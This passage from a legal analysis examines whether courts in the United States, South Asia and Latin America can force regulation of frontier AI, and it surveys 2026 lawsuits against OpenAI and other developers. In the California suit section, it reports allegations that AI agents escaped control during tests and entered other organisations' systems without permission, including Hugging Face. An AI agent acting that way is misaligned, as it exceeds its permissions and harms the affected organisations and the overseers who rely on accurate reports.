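The foundation could ask for a penalty of, say, €100,000 for every month the state missed one of these deadlines. The amount is small, but a missed deadline is easy to prove, and a minister would have to explain each payment to parliament. A penalty for an inadequate assessment would cause more disputes, because the parties would have to return to court to argue about the assessment's quality.

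Even full compliance would not make any model safer by itself. Clause 3 might save lives in an emergency, and the government would learn from clause 2 how often AI already causes trouble. Clause 4 matters most for a later lawsuit, because claimants could use a written admission, as Urgenda did.

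## Why is this kind of suit harder in the United States, and what do plaintiffs there do instead?

A ruling that made a government regulate frontier AI would matter most in the United States, because most of the leading developers are there. But an American claimant would have a much harder time winning one than a Dutch or German claimant. Federal judges recognise almost no positive obligations, hear only people with a concrete injury that a court can remedy, and avoid questions they think belong to politicians. International law doesn't help much either. The United States ratified the UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, but declared that people could not enforce its main articles directly in American courts.

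These obstacles help to explain why American critics of AI mostly sue the companies.

### A constitution that limits the government

In the early 1980s, social workers in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, received repeated reports that a man was beating his small son, Joshua DeShaney. They once took Joshua into care but returned him. In 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. Joshua's mother sued the county under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids the states to deprive anyone of life or liberty without due process of law.

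The Supreme Court rejected her claim by six votes to three in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). It held that the clause limits what a state may do and does not guarantee anyone a minimum level of safety. The European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite result on similar facts in *Z and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2001), where a local authority had left four children with abusive parents for years.

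Even a law that requires officials to act may not help a plaintiff. In 1999 a Colorado woman, Jessica Gonzales, had a restraining order against her husband when he took their three daughters. She called the police repeatedly, but they did nothing, and he murdered the girls. Colorado law required officers to use every reasonable means to enforce such orders. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court held that she still had no personal right to enforcement under the federal constitution, because the police traditionally have discretion. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found in 2011 that the United States had violated her rights, but its findings do not bind American courts.

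There are two exceptions. The government must protect people it holds in custody, such as prisoners, and most federal appeals courts also hold officials responsible for a danger they created. In one case a police officer arrested a driver at night, had the car towed and left the passenger alone in a high-crime area, where a stranger raped her. The appeals court let her sue.

Someone suing over AI could argue that the federal government helps to create the danger by buying AI models and offering companies public land for data centres. But the federal appeals court for the western states, including California, applies the exception for state-created dangers narrowly. In 2020 Seattle withdrew its police from a few blocks that protesters had occupied, and a gunman killed a nineteen-year-old there. In *Sinclair v. City of Seattle* (2023), the judges accepted that the city had helped to create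 the danger, but dismissed his mother's claim because the danger threatened everyone in the area and not her son in particular. A claim over an AI catastrophe could fail for the same reason, since it too would threaten everyone. In *Neubauer*, by contrast, the German court let individuals sue over a danger that affects nearly everyone.

The exception would not help against deregulation either. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order by his predecessor that had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The judges in *DeShaney* reasoned that the county, by returning Joshua, had left him no worse off than if it had never taken him in. Although revoking the order looks like an act rather than an omission, the government could likewise argue that it left people no worse off than if the order, which had lasted little more than a year, had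 never existed.

### Who may sue in a federal court

A plaintiff in a federal court must show a concrete injury that is actual or imminent, that the defendant caused it, and that a judgment would probably repair it. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court said this is much harder to show when the plaintiff's complaint is that the government regulates someone else too little.

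Standing is especially hard to establish for a predicted injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government would probably intercept their calls to foreign clients and sources. Some had paid for flights to avoid using the phone. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that they lacked standing, because the interception depended on several uncertain steps and people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen. A claim based on fear of an AI-designed virus depends on even more uncertain steps. The court has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead of near certainty, but experts would dispute whether the risk of such a virus is substantial.

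*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the closest plaintiffs have come to a federal court victory over government inaction. The Environmental Protection Agency had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and the Supreme Court held 5–4 that its reasons were unlawful. Massachusetts had standing partly because rising seas were already taking its coast. More importantly, the Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate air pollutants that it judged dangerous. No federal statute requires an agency to do the same for AI models, and courts can compel an agency to take only specific steps that a statute requires.

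Judges may also decline a case because it raises a political question, such as one they have no workable legal standard for deciding. The Hawaii resident who sued OpenAI writes in Scientific American that the company asked the court to dismiss his case on this ground, arguing that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. He had sued after two years of failed attempts to get AI safety bills through Hawaii's legislature. If OpenAI's argument works for a private company, it would be even stronger for the federal government.

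### The end of Juliana

*Juliana v. United States*, the best-funded attempt to win an American *Urgenda*, lasted almost ten years. In August 2015, 21 children and young adults sued the federal government in Oregon with the help of Our Children's Trust, a law firm that represents young people in climate cases. They argued that the government had known for decades that fossil fuels were dangerous but had continued to subsidise and permit them. In 2016 Judge Ann Aiken let the case proceed, recognising a right to a climate capable of sustaining human life.

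An appeals court stopped the case in January 2020 by two votes to one. The majority accepted for the time being that government policy had contributed to concrete injuries suffered by the young people, one of whom had left her home because of water scarcity. But the plaintiffs had asked for a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions, and the majority "reluctantly" concluded that it had no power to order one. Judges would have had to decide for decades whether the government was doing enough, with no legal standard to apply. In her dissent, Judge Josephine Staton compared the government to one that switches off its only defences while an asteroid approaches.

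The plaintiffs then narrowed the case to a request for a declaration that the government had violated their rights, and Aiken let them continue. In May 2024 the appeals court ordered her to dismiss the case, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear it.

Our Children's Trust next tried a narrower case, *Lighthiser v. Trump*, filed in Montana in May 2025. Its 22 young plaintiffs challenged three of the president's executive orders promoting fossil fuels, instead of the government's whole policy. After two days of testimony, Judge Dana Christensen found overwhelming evidence that climate change was harming them and that the orders would make it worse. He still dismissed the case in October 2025, because enforcing the injunction they wanted would have required him to examine an unknown number of agency decisions and decide whether each one followed the forbidden orders. He thought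 *Juliana* ruled this out. The plaintiffs' lawyers announced an appeal.

These plaintiffs had doctors' reports and had lived through smoke-filled summers, and the government hardly contested the basic science, but they still lost on the remedy. A plaintiff who feared a future AI catastrophe would probably lose earlier, on injury, and even one who could show injury would face the same objection to the remedy.

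### What state constitutions add

Each of the 50 states has its own constitution and courts, and the federal rules on standing don't bind those courts. State constitutions also contain duties to act, which the federal one mostly lacks. Washington's makes it the state's "paramount duty" to provide amply for the education of all children. In 2012 the state's supreme court held that the legislature was underfunding schools, and from 2015 until 2018 the court fined the state $100,000 a day. So American judges can enforce a duty to act if the text clearly imposes one. The Washington judges also had a benchmark, because the legislature had defined a basic education in reforms that it then didn't fund.

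Montana's constitution protects a "clean and healthful environment" for present and future generations. In *Held v. Montana*, sixteen young people challenged a state law that forbade agencies to consider greenhouse gas emissions when reviewing projects such as power plants and mines. They won at trial in 2023, and Montana's supreme court upheld the ruling six to one in December 2024. Much like the Dutch judges, the court rejected the state's argument that its emissions were too small to matter. It also relied on its earlier case law, in which it had written that people can invoke the constitution before dead fish float on the rivers.

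The remedy in *Held* was modest because the trial judge had already refused to order a statewide plan for cutting emissions, so the courts only had to strike down a statute. *Held* resembles *Neubauer* in this way, since in both cases the judges could strike down an existing law. In 2025 Montana's legislature narrowed what agencies must assess.

Other states' clauses are less useful than their wording suggests.

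| State | Protected interest | What happened in court | Use for an AI claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | Clean and healthful environment | Judges struck down the ban on considering greenhouse gases | Possible for engineered organisms that harm nature |
| Pennsylvania | Clean air, pure water and public natural resources | In 2017 judges told the state to spend gas royalties from public forests on conservation | Very little |
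| New York | Clean air and water, and a healthful environment | In 2024 an appeals court refused to make the state act against a private landfill | Little, because AI developers are private too |
| Hawaii | Clean and healthful environment, as environmental laws define it | In 2024 the state settled with 13 young people and promised to end transport emissions by 2045 | Little without a law that covers AI |
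| Illinois | Healthful environment, which people may enforce against public and private parties | In 1995 judges held that the clause creates no new kind of lawsuit | The claimant would need another legal basis |

The New York case is the most discouraging for someone who wants a state to control private companies. Residents near Rochester complained about a landfill's smell and emissions, and the judges held that the clause did not let them force officials to take enforcement action against the landfill's owner.

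Clauses on public health fit AI-assisted biological weapons better than clauses on the environment do. Michigan's constitution provides that the legislature "shall pass suitable laws for the protection and promotion of the public health". This explicitly obliges the legislature to act, and a laboratory-made epidemic is a matter of public health. A Michigan claimant could ask for rules on companies that sell synthetic DNA or for tests of AI models that give biological advice. But Michigan already has extensive health laws, and the word "suitable" leaves the choice of laws to the legislature. The claimant would need something like Washington's unfunded school reforms, such as an official finding that a specific protection is necessary.

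Montana has the strongest constitutional clause on the environment of any state, but it has made AI rules harder to introduce. Its 2025 "Right to Compute" law lets the government restrict private use of computing power only where a compelling reason, such as public safety, makes this necessary.

### Challenges to state AI laws

Even if a state court ordered a legislature to regulate frontier AI, Congress could override the resulting law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to withhold some federal funds from states with AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. Only Congress, or an agency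 using powers that Congress gave it, can override a state law, so the executive order can't do so by itself.

Companies can also challenge state AI laws in court. Besides its free speech claim, xAI argues in its suit against Colorado that the state's law regulates development that takes place entirely outside Colorado, leaves important terms undefined, and treats people unequally by allowing discrimination meant to increase diversity (Cahill 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*).

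Two of these arguments could affect a frontier AI law. Any state other than California would mostly be regulating work done elsewhere, so developers would object that the law reaches too far beyond the state's borders. The Supreme Court weakened that objection in 2023 when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the pigs lived in other states. The free speech argument is stronger against rules about what a chatbot may say than against rules about securing a test environment, but a duty to publish safety reports might count as compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and disinformation.

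A judge who ordered a state to pass a law would expose it to all of these risks, whereas a state that legislates by choice decides which ones to take.

### Attorneys general against OpenAI

American states have used their existing laws instead. Each state has an attorney general, usually elected, who can sue companies that deceive consumers or endanger the public.

Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of selling ChatGPT as safe while it encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and made children dependent. Its ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that harms the health or comfort of a whole community. The state asks for damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and orders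 on children's data and misleading advertising. It relies only on Florida law and expressly disclaims federal claims, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to a federal court.

Florida's complaint against OpenAI mentions human extinction only briefly, in the count on defective design. That changed on 28 September, when the state asked for a temporary injunction. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), Florida wants OpenAI to stop developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, and to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in the state. Attorney General James Uthmeier relied on Altman's own calls for a slower pace. As quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026), he wrote that it was rare for defendants to have "publicly endorsed" an injunction,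 and he invited Altman to join the request.

The argument is clever, but Altman asked for rules that bind the whole industry. OpenAI's spokesperson made the same point in reply and noted that the company had already paused training its most capable models. The order would also go well beyond the original complaint, which concerns a chatbot that Floridians use. A judge in rural Highlands County would have to decide whether unreleased models in San Francisco endanger Florida so urgently that she must act before a trial.

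On 14 October eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Their cases rest on consumer protection law and mostly concern harm to children and misleading claims about safety. But Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. Idaho's lawyers wrote of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

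Nobody knows how to demonstrate such alignment, so a strict order of this kind would amount to a ban. A judge who asked only for reasonable evidence would hardly solve the problem, because the parties would argue about what is reasonable each time OpenAI trained a model.

California's suit of 16 November deals more with past events. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco over the company's testing, including the July attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI told his investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80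 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state argues that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about its safety and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also argues that the testing is a public nuisance because the possible harm outweighs the social value of testing unsafely. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to end these practices, give up any profits from them, remove the danger and pay $2,500 per violation. OpenAI responded that he was singling it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports.

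Of the state suits, California's gives a judge the most factual questions to decide. She can determine whether OpenAI's statements were true, whether its agents broke into computers and whether its test environments had the safeguards it described, all without forming an opinion on human extinction. The hardest part would be wording the order, since the state would have to explain which security measures are enough.

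### The nonprofits' suit to halt new models

The 12 November suit seeks far more. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Former New Jersey attorney general Matthew Platkin leads their legal team, which includes a lawyer from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that had already gone to court over AI in September.

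The plaintiffs want the companies to stop developing and releasing new frontier models. According to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*, they also want to prohibit work on systems that keep improving themselves without human oversight. Platkin told Common Dreams that the companies create a public nuisance by knowingly building systems that pose a catastrophic risk.

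The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own words. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world, and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there is about a 25 percent chance things will go very badly. More unusually, it cites Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, in which the company warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies word such warnings cautiously, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so this one is weaker evidence than it seems. But having told investors about the risk, Anthropic would find it hard to dismiss it as science fiction in court.

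These statements help plaintiffs in some of the ways the Dutch minister's letter helped Urgenda, because the defendant itself has described the danger. But they don't provide a legal standard. Amodei's 25 percent is a guess, and nobody has said what percentage the law would allow.

The nonprofits chose the Unfair Competition Law probably because a private person in California can sue over a public nuisance only if it harms her differently from the rest of the public. That law lets them argue that a nuisance is an unlawful business practice, but they must still have lost money or property because of it. In 2023 California's supreme court made this easier for organisations to show by accepting that a medical association had lost money or property when it diverted staff time to fighting an insurer's policy. The plaintiffs would presumably say that they have spent time and money in the same way.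 A federal judge applying *Clapper* might not accept that.

In a similar case, *Sierra Club v. Exxon Mobil*, environmental groups argued that Exxon had created a public nuisance by producing single-use plastics and misleading people about recycling. Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Must Defend Sierra Club's California Nuisance Lawsuit* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a federal judge let the nuisance claim proceed but found that the groups had not properly alleged a violation of the Unfair Competition Law, and gave them 30 days to try again. The AI plaintiffs' only claim is under that law. State judges need not follow the federal ruling, but the companies will certainly cite it.

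Another California case looks better for plaintiffs. A trial judge let a nuisance claim against PepsiCo over a lawful, everyday product go forward, and in January 2026 an appeals court declined to step in early, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which opposes the claim (*People of the State of California v. PepsiCo, Inc*, 2026). The appeals court did not rule on the merits of the claim.

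Courts outside California have been less willing to apply nuisance law broadly. California judges held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint that was poisoning children in their homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because nuisance law did not cover the sale of products. Many people had already been hurt in both cases, whereas the AI plaintiffs must persuade a judge to stop conduct mainly because of harm that has not happened yet.

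California judges can also refuse an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to decide complex economic policy, as an order freezing research at five of the world's richest companies clearly would. The plaintiffs would have a better chance with a fallback request, such as an order that the companies let independent experts inspect their tests of agents that can hack.

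| Suit | Legal basis | Main order sought | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | Deceptive trade practices, negligence, product liability, nuisance | No new OpenAI models without independent approval | Motion pending in mid-November |
| Eight states, October 2026 | State consumer protection laws | Safer ChatGPT, and in some suits limits on self-improving models | No known ruling |
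| Four nonprofits, 12 November 2026 | Unfair Competition Law, with nuisance as the unlawful practice | Halt to new frontier models at five companies | No known ruling |
| California, 16 November 2026 | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | End to unsafe testing and misleading statements | No known ruling |

### How these suits differ from Urgenda

These suits challenge the companies' own conduct, so *DeShaney* is no obstacle. The plaintiffs don't have to prove that a government had a positive obligation and neglected it, only that a company broke rules that already apply to every business. The disadvantage is that those rules are general, so the judge has to work out what careful AI development looks like. If Florida wins, the court will in effect have imposed a licensing requirement on OpenAI that no legislature has passed.

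An order would also bind only the defendants. Florida could stop OpenAI while its competitors continued. The nonprofits sued five companies, so an order could reach more of the industry, but a sixth company could still start training. Suits by states sometimes have wider effects through settlements. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and make its platforms safer for children, and Fortune reports that Meta soon urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. But unlike a statute, the settlement did not bind the rest of the industry.

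Citizens have little control over the states' suits. An attorney general decides whether to sue, what to ask for and when to settle. Nobody can force a reluctant one to sue, though voters can replace the attorney general at the next election. In Germany, a student who files a constitutional complaint gets the court to consider whether the state owes her protection, even if she loses.

The suits could still help claimants abroad. If Bonta's figures are right, OpenAI told investigators about dozens of incidents that it had not made public. A Dutch or German government that said it had relied on what companies published would have to explain why it never asked about unpublished incidents.

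## Are courts in South Asia and Latin America more open to such claims?

It is much easier to get a case heard in India, Pakistan, Colombia and Brazil than in the United States, where plaintiffs often lose before a court considers how serious the danger is. Judges there have written workplace rules, set up commissions and ordered a president to protect a forest. On AI, though, India's Supreme Court has mostly sent petitioners to the government. Brazil's Supreme Court has gone furthest, finding in 2025 that Congress had breached the constitution by never passing a law to protect workers from automation.

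### Who can sue, and how

India relaxes its rules on standing and procedure for public interest litigation, meaning suits that anyone may bring on behalf of the public. Article 32 of the constitution lets people go straight to the Supreme Court when the state violates a fundamental right, and Article 226 gives the high courts a similar but wider power. In *S.P. Gupta* (1981), the Supreme Court held that anyone acting in good faith may sue for people too poor or powerless to do so themselves. Judges have accepted letters as petitions and appointed commissioners to establish the facts.

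Indian judges also keep cases open for years. In 1995 T.N. Godavarman Thirumulpad petitioned the Supreme Court about illegal logging in the south of the country, and the court used his case to supervise forests all over India. The case continued after he died in 2016.

Colombia's *tutela*, which dates from the 1991 constitution, is faster. Anyone can ask a judge, without a lawyer and orally if necessary, to protect a fundamental right. The judge has ten days to decide. Colombians file hundreds of thousands of these claims a year, often to make a health insurer pay for treatment. The Constitutional Court can select any of them for review, so a dispute over one family's medical bills can lead to a national rule.

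Most other Latin American countries have some form of *amparo*, a suit to protect constitutional rights that Mexico developed in the nineteenth century. A successful *amparo* traditionally helps only the person who sued, so it suits a farmer whose land the state has seized better than someone who fears an epidemic. But in 2017, in an *amparo* brought by a free speech group, Mexico's Supreme Court ordered Congress to pass a law on government advertising. Without one, officials could reward friendly newspapers with advertising. Congress passed a law in 2018, but the court found it deficient three years later.

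Brazil has two legal actions for challenging the absence of a law. In the direct action for omission, the Supreme Court decides whether Congress has failed to pass a law that the constitution requires. Only certain officials and organizations can bring it, including the prosecutor general and any party with seats in Congress. An ordinary citizen can use the *mandado de injunção* if a missing law prevents her from exercising a constitutional right. The judges can then set rules themselves. In 2007 the Supreme Court applied the private-sector strike rules to public servants, because Congress had never regulated their right to strike.

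### What judges ordered and what governments did

In *Vishaka* (1997), India's Supreme Court wrote rules against sexual harassment at work because no statute dealt with it. Women's groups had asked the court to act after the 1992 gang rape of Bhanwari Devi, a social worker in Rajasthan who had tried to stop a child marriage. The judges drew on the UN convention on discrimination against women. Their rules required employers to ban harassment and set up complaints committees led by women, and were binding until parliament legislated.

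Parliament took sixteen years to pass a statute. In 2012, the year before it did, the court found that many employers and states were still not following the guidelines properly. An AI claimant in India would most like to repeat *Vishaka*, because the court issued the guidelines itself, without waiting for parliament or ordering it to act. But the judges could describe what a decent employer does, and they had a treaty that India had ratified. An AI claimant has no comparable source for rules on testing frontier models.

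In Pakistan, the farmer Asghar Leghari complained in 2015 that the government had adopted a climate policy and a plan for carrying it out, then done almost nothing. The Lahore High Court agreed that the delay violated people's fundamental rights. It told ministries to name officials responsible for the plan and set up a 21-member commission to monitor progress. The commission later reported that the authorities had carried out about two thirds of the priority measures, and the court dissolved it in 2018. The judge could supervise the government's progress because the government had written the list of measures itself. A claimant could bring a similar case in any country whose government has published an AI safety plan and neglected it.

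In April 2018, Colombia's Supreme Court ruled for 25 children and young adults who had sued over deforestation in the Amazon, which the government had promised to end by 2020. The court gave the government four months to produce an action plan and five months to agree on an "intergenerational pact" for the forest with the claimants, scientists and local communities. It also declared the Colombian Amazon a legal subject with rights of its own.

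Colombia's government missed the court's deadlines, and the claimants' lawyers spent years trying to enforce the order. The country lost about 220,000 hectares of forest in 2017, 79,000 in 2023 and 114,000 in 2024. The order probably contributed less to the fall since 2017 than a change of government and an armed group that for a time forbade farmers in its territory to cut down trees.

In Brazil, four political parties sued because President Bolsonaro's government had left the national climate fund largely idle in 2019. In July 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the government to keep the fund running and not freeze its money. The fund had more than 10 billion reais to lend in 2024, although by then Brazil had a president who wanted to use it. This was the simplest of the four orders to check, because it is easy to see whether a fund is paying out money.

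### How Indian judges treat dangerous technology

Whether the precautionary principle obliges a state to act is contested in Europe. India's Supreme Court made the principle part of Indian environmental law in 1996, in a case about tanneries polluting drinking water, and held that whoever wants to change the environment must prove that the change is harmless. A claimant in an AI case would want the burden of proof shifted in the same way.

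The court has been more cautious with technologies the government supports. In 2013 it refused to stop the nuclear power plant at Kudankulam, on India's southern coast, although local people feared an accident like the one at Fukushima. The judges deferred to the government's experts, much as the German court did in *Kalkar*, but unlike that court they also issued fifteen detailed safety directions.

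India's dispute over genetically modified crops is an even better guide to how an AI case might go. Campaigners asked the Supreme Court for a moratorium in the mid-2000s. The court appointed a committee of experts, who disagreed about field trials. In July 2024, two judges split over whether to cancel the government's approval of a modified mustard and referred the question to a larger bench. They agreed only that the government should draw up a national policy. After almost twenty years, the campaigners had delayed the technology but had not obtained the rules they wanted.

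### The Indian petitions on AI

Three petitions reached India's Supreme Court in 2026. In one, the advocate Narendra Kumar Goswami asked for public audits within six weeks, steps towards a statute, and an expert committee to write binding guidelines on the state's own use of AI. At the hearing he asked only for a sworn list of the high-risk systems that ministries use or plan to use, according to The Siasat Daily's *SC asks authorities to consider suggestions on AI ethics rules*. The judges declined to order even that, disposing of the petition on 13 August without deciding its merits and asking the authorities to consider his suggestions.

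This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a modest request will succeed where an ambitious one fails. Goswami asked for information that only the government has, and judges need no technical knowledge to order its disclosure. But his petition also asked for a whole regulatory system, and the judges treated all of it as a matter of policy. A petition for that information alone might have done better.

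The petition on covert manipulation by social media and AI, which the court refused on 30 November, got slightly further. According to Hindustan Times, the judges called the issue one of "seminal importance" and directed the authorities to examine a submission the petitioner had sent them in October. They also said that the court's 2017 privacy judgment provided the constitutional basis for her claim. A later petitioner could quote that remark, though privacy is a rather different ground from the right to life.

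The third dispute began in Gujarat and concerns deepfakes, realistic fake videos, images or recordings made with AI. The advocate Vikas Vijay Nair asked the high court there for compulsory labels, removal deadlines and police procedures. Hindustan Times' *Gujarat HC seeks responses on PIL against misuse of deepfake targeting authorities* reports that the state's own lawyer told the judges of "terrible and widespread misuse". The parties therefore did not dispute that the danger existed, which had also helped Urgenda.

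The Gujarat High Court acted more boldly than the Supreme Court had. It ordered X to join Sahyog, a government portal through which officials tell platforms to remove content. X asked the court in August to modify the order, according to Live Law's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). In September the Supreme Court suspended the proceedings because the national government wanted it to take over the case, as Business Standard's *SC stays Gujarat HC proceedings on PIL seeking regulation of deepfakes* reports. Related petitions are pending in the high courts of Karnataka and Bombay. If the Supreme Court takes them all, one bench will decide for the whole country, and petitioners will lose the chance to find a more sympathetic high court.

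The Supreme Court has, however, agreed to hear a petition from a school in Indore, which argues that the state has failed to protect children from grooming and other foreseeable risks on social media. The judges asked the government to reply and listed the case for 7 December, according to Business Standard's *SC seeks Centre, NCPCR's response on social media risks to children* (2026). This doesn't commit the court to anything, and the school's requests are as ambitious as Goswami's. But the school could point to particular children whom strangers had contacted or bullies had harassed, while a petition on frontier AI would be about people who have not yet been harmed.

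### Brazil's ruling on automation

Article 7 of Brazil's 1988 constitution gives workers a right to "protection in the face of automation, as provided by law", but Congress never passed the law. In 2022 the prosecutor general brought a direct action for omission, arguing among other things that the state owed workers sufficient protection, which is the idea behind the German *Untermaßverbot*.

In *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 73* (2025), Brazil's Supreme Court unanimously found Congress in breach and gave it 24 months to legislate. The Senate and the lower house had replied that they were working on legislation, and the lower house had listed fifteen bills, the oldest from 1988. Justice Cármen Lúcia recalled debating one such bill in 1993 or 1994 with Luís Roberto Barroso, the judge responsible for the case. Barroso spoke at length about AI, which he expected to have a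 larger structural effect than earlier industrial revolutions.

Brazil's Supreme Court gave Congress until October 2027 to legislate on protecting workers. Barroso had not wanted to set a deadline, and the government's lawyers had argued that any deadline would violate the separation of powers. Justice Flávio Dino persuaded his colleagues to set one, saying it would prompt Congress to do its duty without coercing it, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *STF dá prazo para Congresso legislar sobre proteção de trabalhadores* (2025).

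It is unclear what will happen if Congress misses the deadline. According to BOL's *STF dá 24 meses para Congresso editar lei que proteja trabalhador* (2025), Justice Alexandre de Moraes thought the court could then set some protective rules itself, and two judges said workers could sue individually in the meantime. Past deadlines have been weak. In a ruling on extra pay for arduous work, the Supremo Tribunal Federal (2024) described eighteen months as a reasonable time frame but did not impose it on Congress. Congress missed the eighteen-month deadline the court set in 2023 for a law on paternity leave.

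Claimants seeking AI regulation can use part of this ruling. In a case where AI was central to the argument, a national supreme court rejected the excuse that bills were pending. But the judges relied on a clause that expressly calls for a law on automation, and they were concerned with jobs. They also wrote that protecting workers cannot mean limiting technological progress. Lawyers for a government or an AI company would quote that sentence against anyone asking the court to slow frontier AI.

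Article 225 of the same constitution would be a better basis. It requires public authorities to control the production, sale and use of techniques, methods and substances that pose a risk to life, to the quality of life and to the environment. Few constitutions come so close to describing what an AI claimant wants, and a political party could bring the case. The government would reply that the article is in the chapter on the environment and was meant for things like pesticides. However, Brazilian judges have reassessed a product's danger before, holding in 2017 that a federal law allowing one type of asbestos had become unconstitutional because scientists had learned more about the harm.

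### Colombia and Chile

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered an appeal judge's use of ChatGPT in a ruling. The case was a *tutela* that a mother had brought for her autistic son, whose insurer was charging fees for his care. The court found that the judge had not violated the right to a fair trial, because he had reached his decision before using the chatbot. It also ordered the council that administers the courts to circulate the judgment and write guidelines on AI.

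The council sent the ruling to judicial staff nationwide in September 2024, in the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *Circular PCSJC24-37* (2024), and adopted AI guidelines that December. The court got the rules it ordered within months, but its order went to the judiciary's own administration, which had every reason to cooperate. In 2026 the Supreme Court punished a lawyer for submitting legal material that an AI tool had invented, according to El Cronista's *La Corte Suprema falló en contra de los empleados que utilizan ChatGPT* (2026).

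Chile's Supreme Court went further in August 2023, when it ordered the American company Emotiv to delete a user's brain data and told the public health institute and the customs service to examine Emotiv's headset before anyone sold it in Chile. The user, Guido Girardi, was a former senator who had promoted a constitutional amendment protecting brain activity. The headset records the brain's electrical signals, and Emotiv stored his data and would not let him export it without a paid licence. He sued using the *recurso de protección*, Chile's version of the *amparo*.

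The judges ordered regulators to check a foreign company's new technology before sale, which is roughly what AI claimants want for frontier models. No implementing statute existed, because a bill the Senate passed in 2021 was still in the lower house. But Girardi was a customer whose data the company held, and the constitution had expressly protected brain activity since 2021. The judgment is final, though it binds only the parties.

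| Dispute | What the claimant wanted | Latest known position, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| India, Goswami | Rules and audits for the state's own AI | Court left it to the government in August |
| India, Gujarat deepfake petition | Labels, removal deadlines, police procedures | Supreme Court suspended it in September |
| India, manipulation by AI | A right to mental independence | Court left it to the government on 30 November |
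| Brazil, automation | A law protecting workers | Congress has until October 2027 |
| Colombia, judge's use of ChatGPT | Cheaper care for a child | Council adopted AI guidelines in 2024 |
| Chile, Emotiv | Deletion of brain data and other safeguards | Final since 2023 |

### Slow courts and tighter limits

Easy filing can also lead to delay. India's Supreme Court has roughly 90,000 cases pending, and judges who hear dozens of matters in a morning have good reason to send a complicated petition to a ministry. Brazil's Supreme Court suspended thousands of cases on the status of platform workers and other contractors until it could settle the question. It had still not done so by June 2026, when a judge let the lower courts resume, as Gazeta's *A insegurança jurídica como precedente* (2026) complains. A case about frontier AI could face a similar delay, during which the models may change completely.

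Politicians have also begun to restrict these courts, most drastically in Pakistan. A constitutional amendment of October 2024 added a right to a healthy environment, but it also barred judges from giving directions beyond those an application requests. A claimant who wanted a commission like the one in *Leghari* would therefore have to request it in the application. In November 2025 another amendment moved constitutional cases from the Supreme Court to a new Federal Constitutional Court, whose first judges the president appointed on the prime minister's advice. Mansoor Ali Shah, the judge who had decided *Leghari* and later joined the Supreme Court, resigned in protest.

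In October 2025 Mexico narrowed the *amparo* by statute. A claimant must now show a real and present injury that distinguishes her from other people, which would exclude almost anyone who fears an AI catastrophe. Brazil's Congress is resisting court-imposed deadlines for legislation. In November 2026 the lower house asked the Supreme Court to withdraw two 180-day deadlines that Justice Dino had set for laws on the shorter working week, though the first four judges to vote sided with him, according to Último Segundo's *STF forma 4 a 0 a favor das regras de Dino* (2026).

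### Reaching companies abroad

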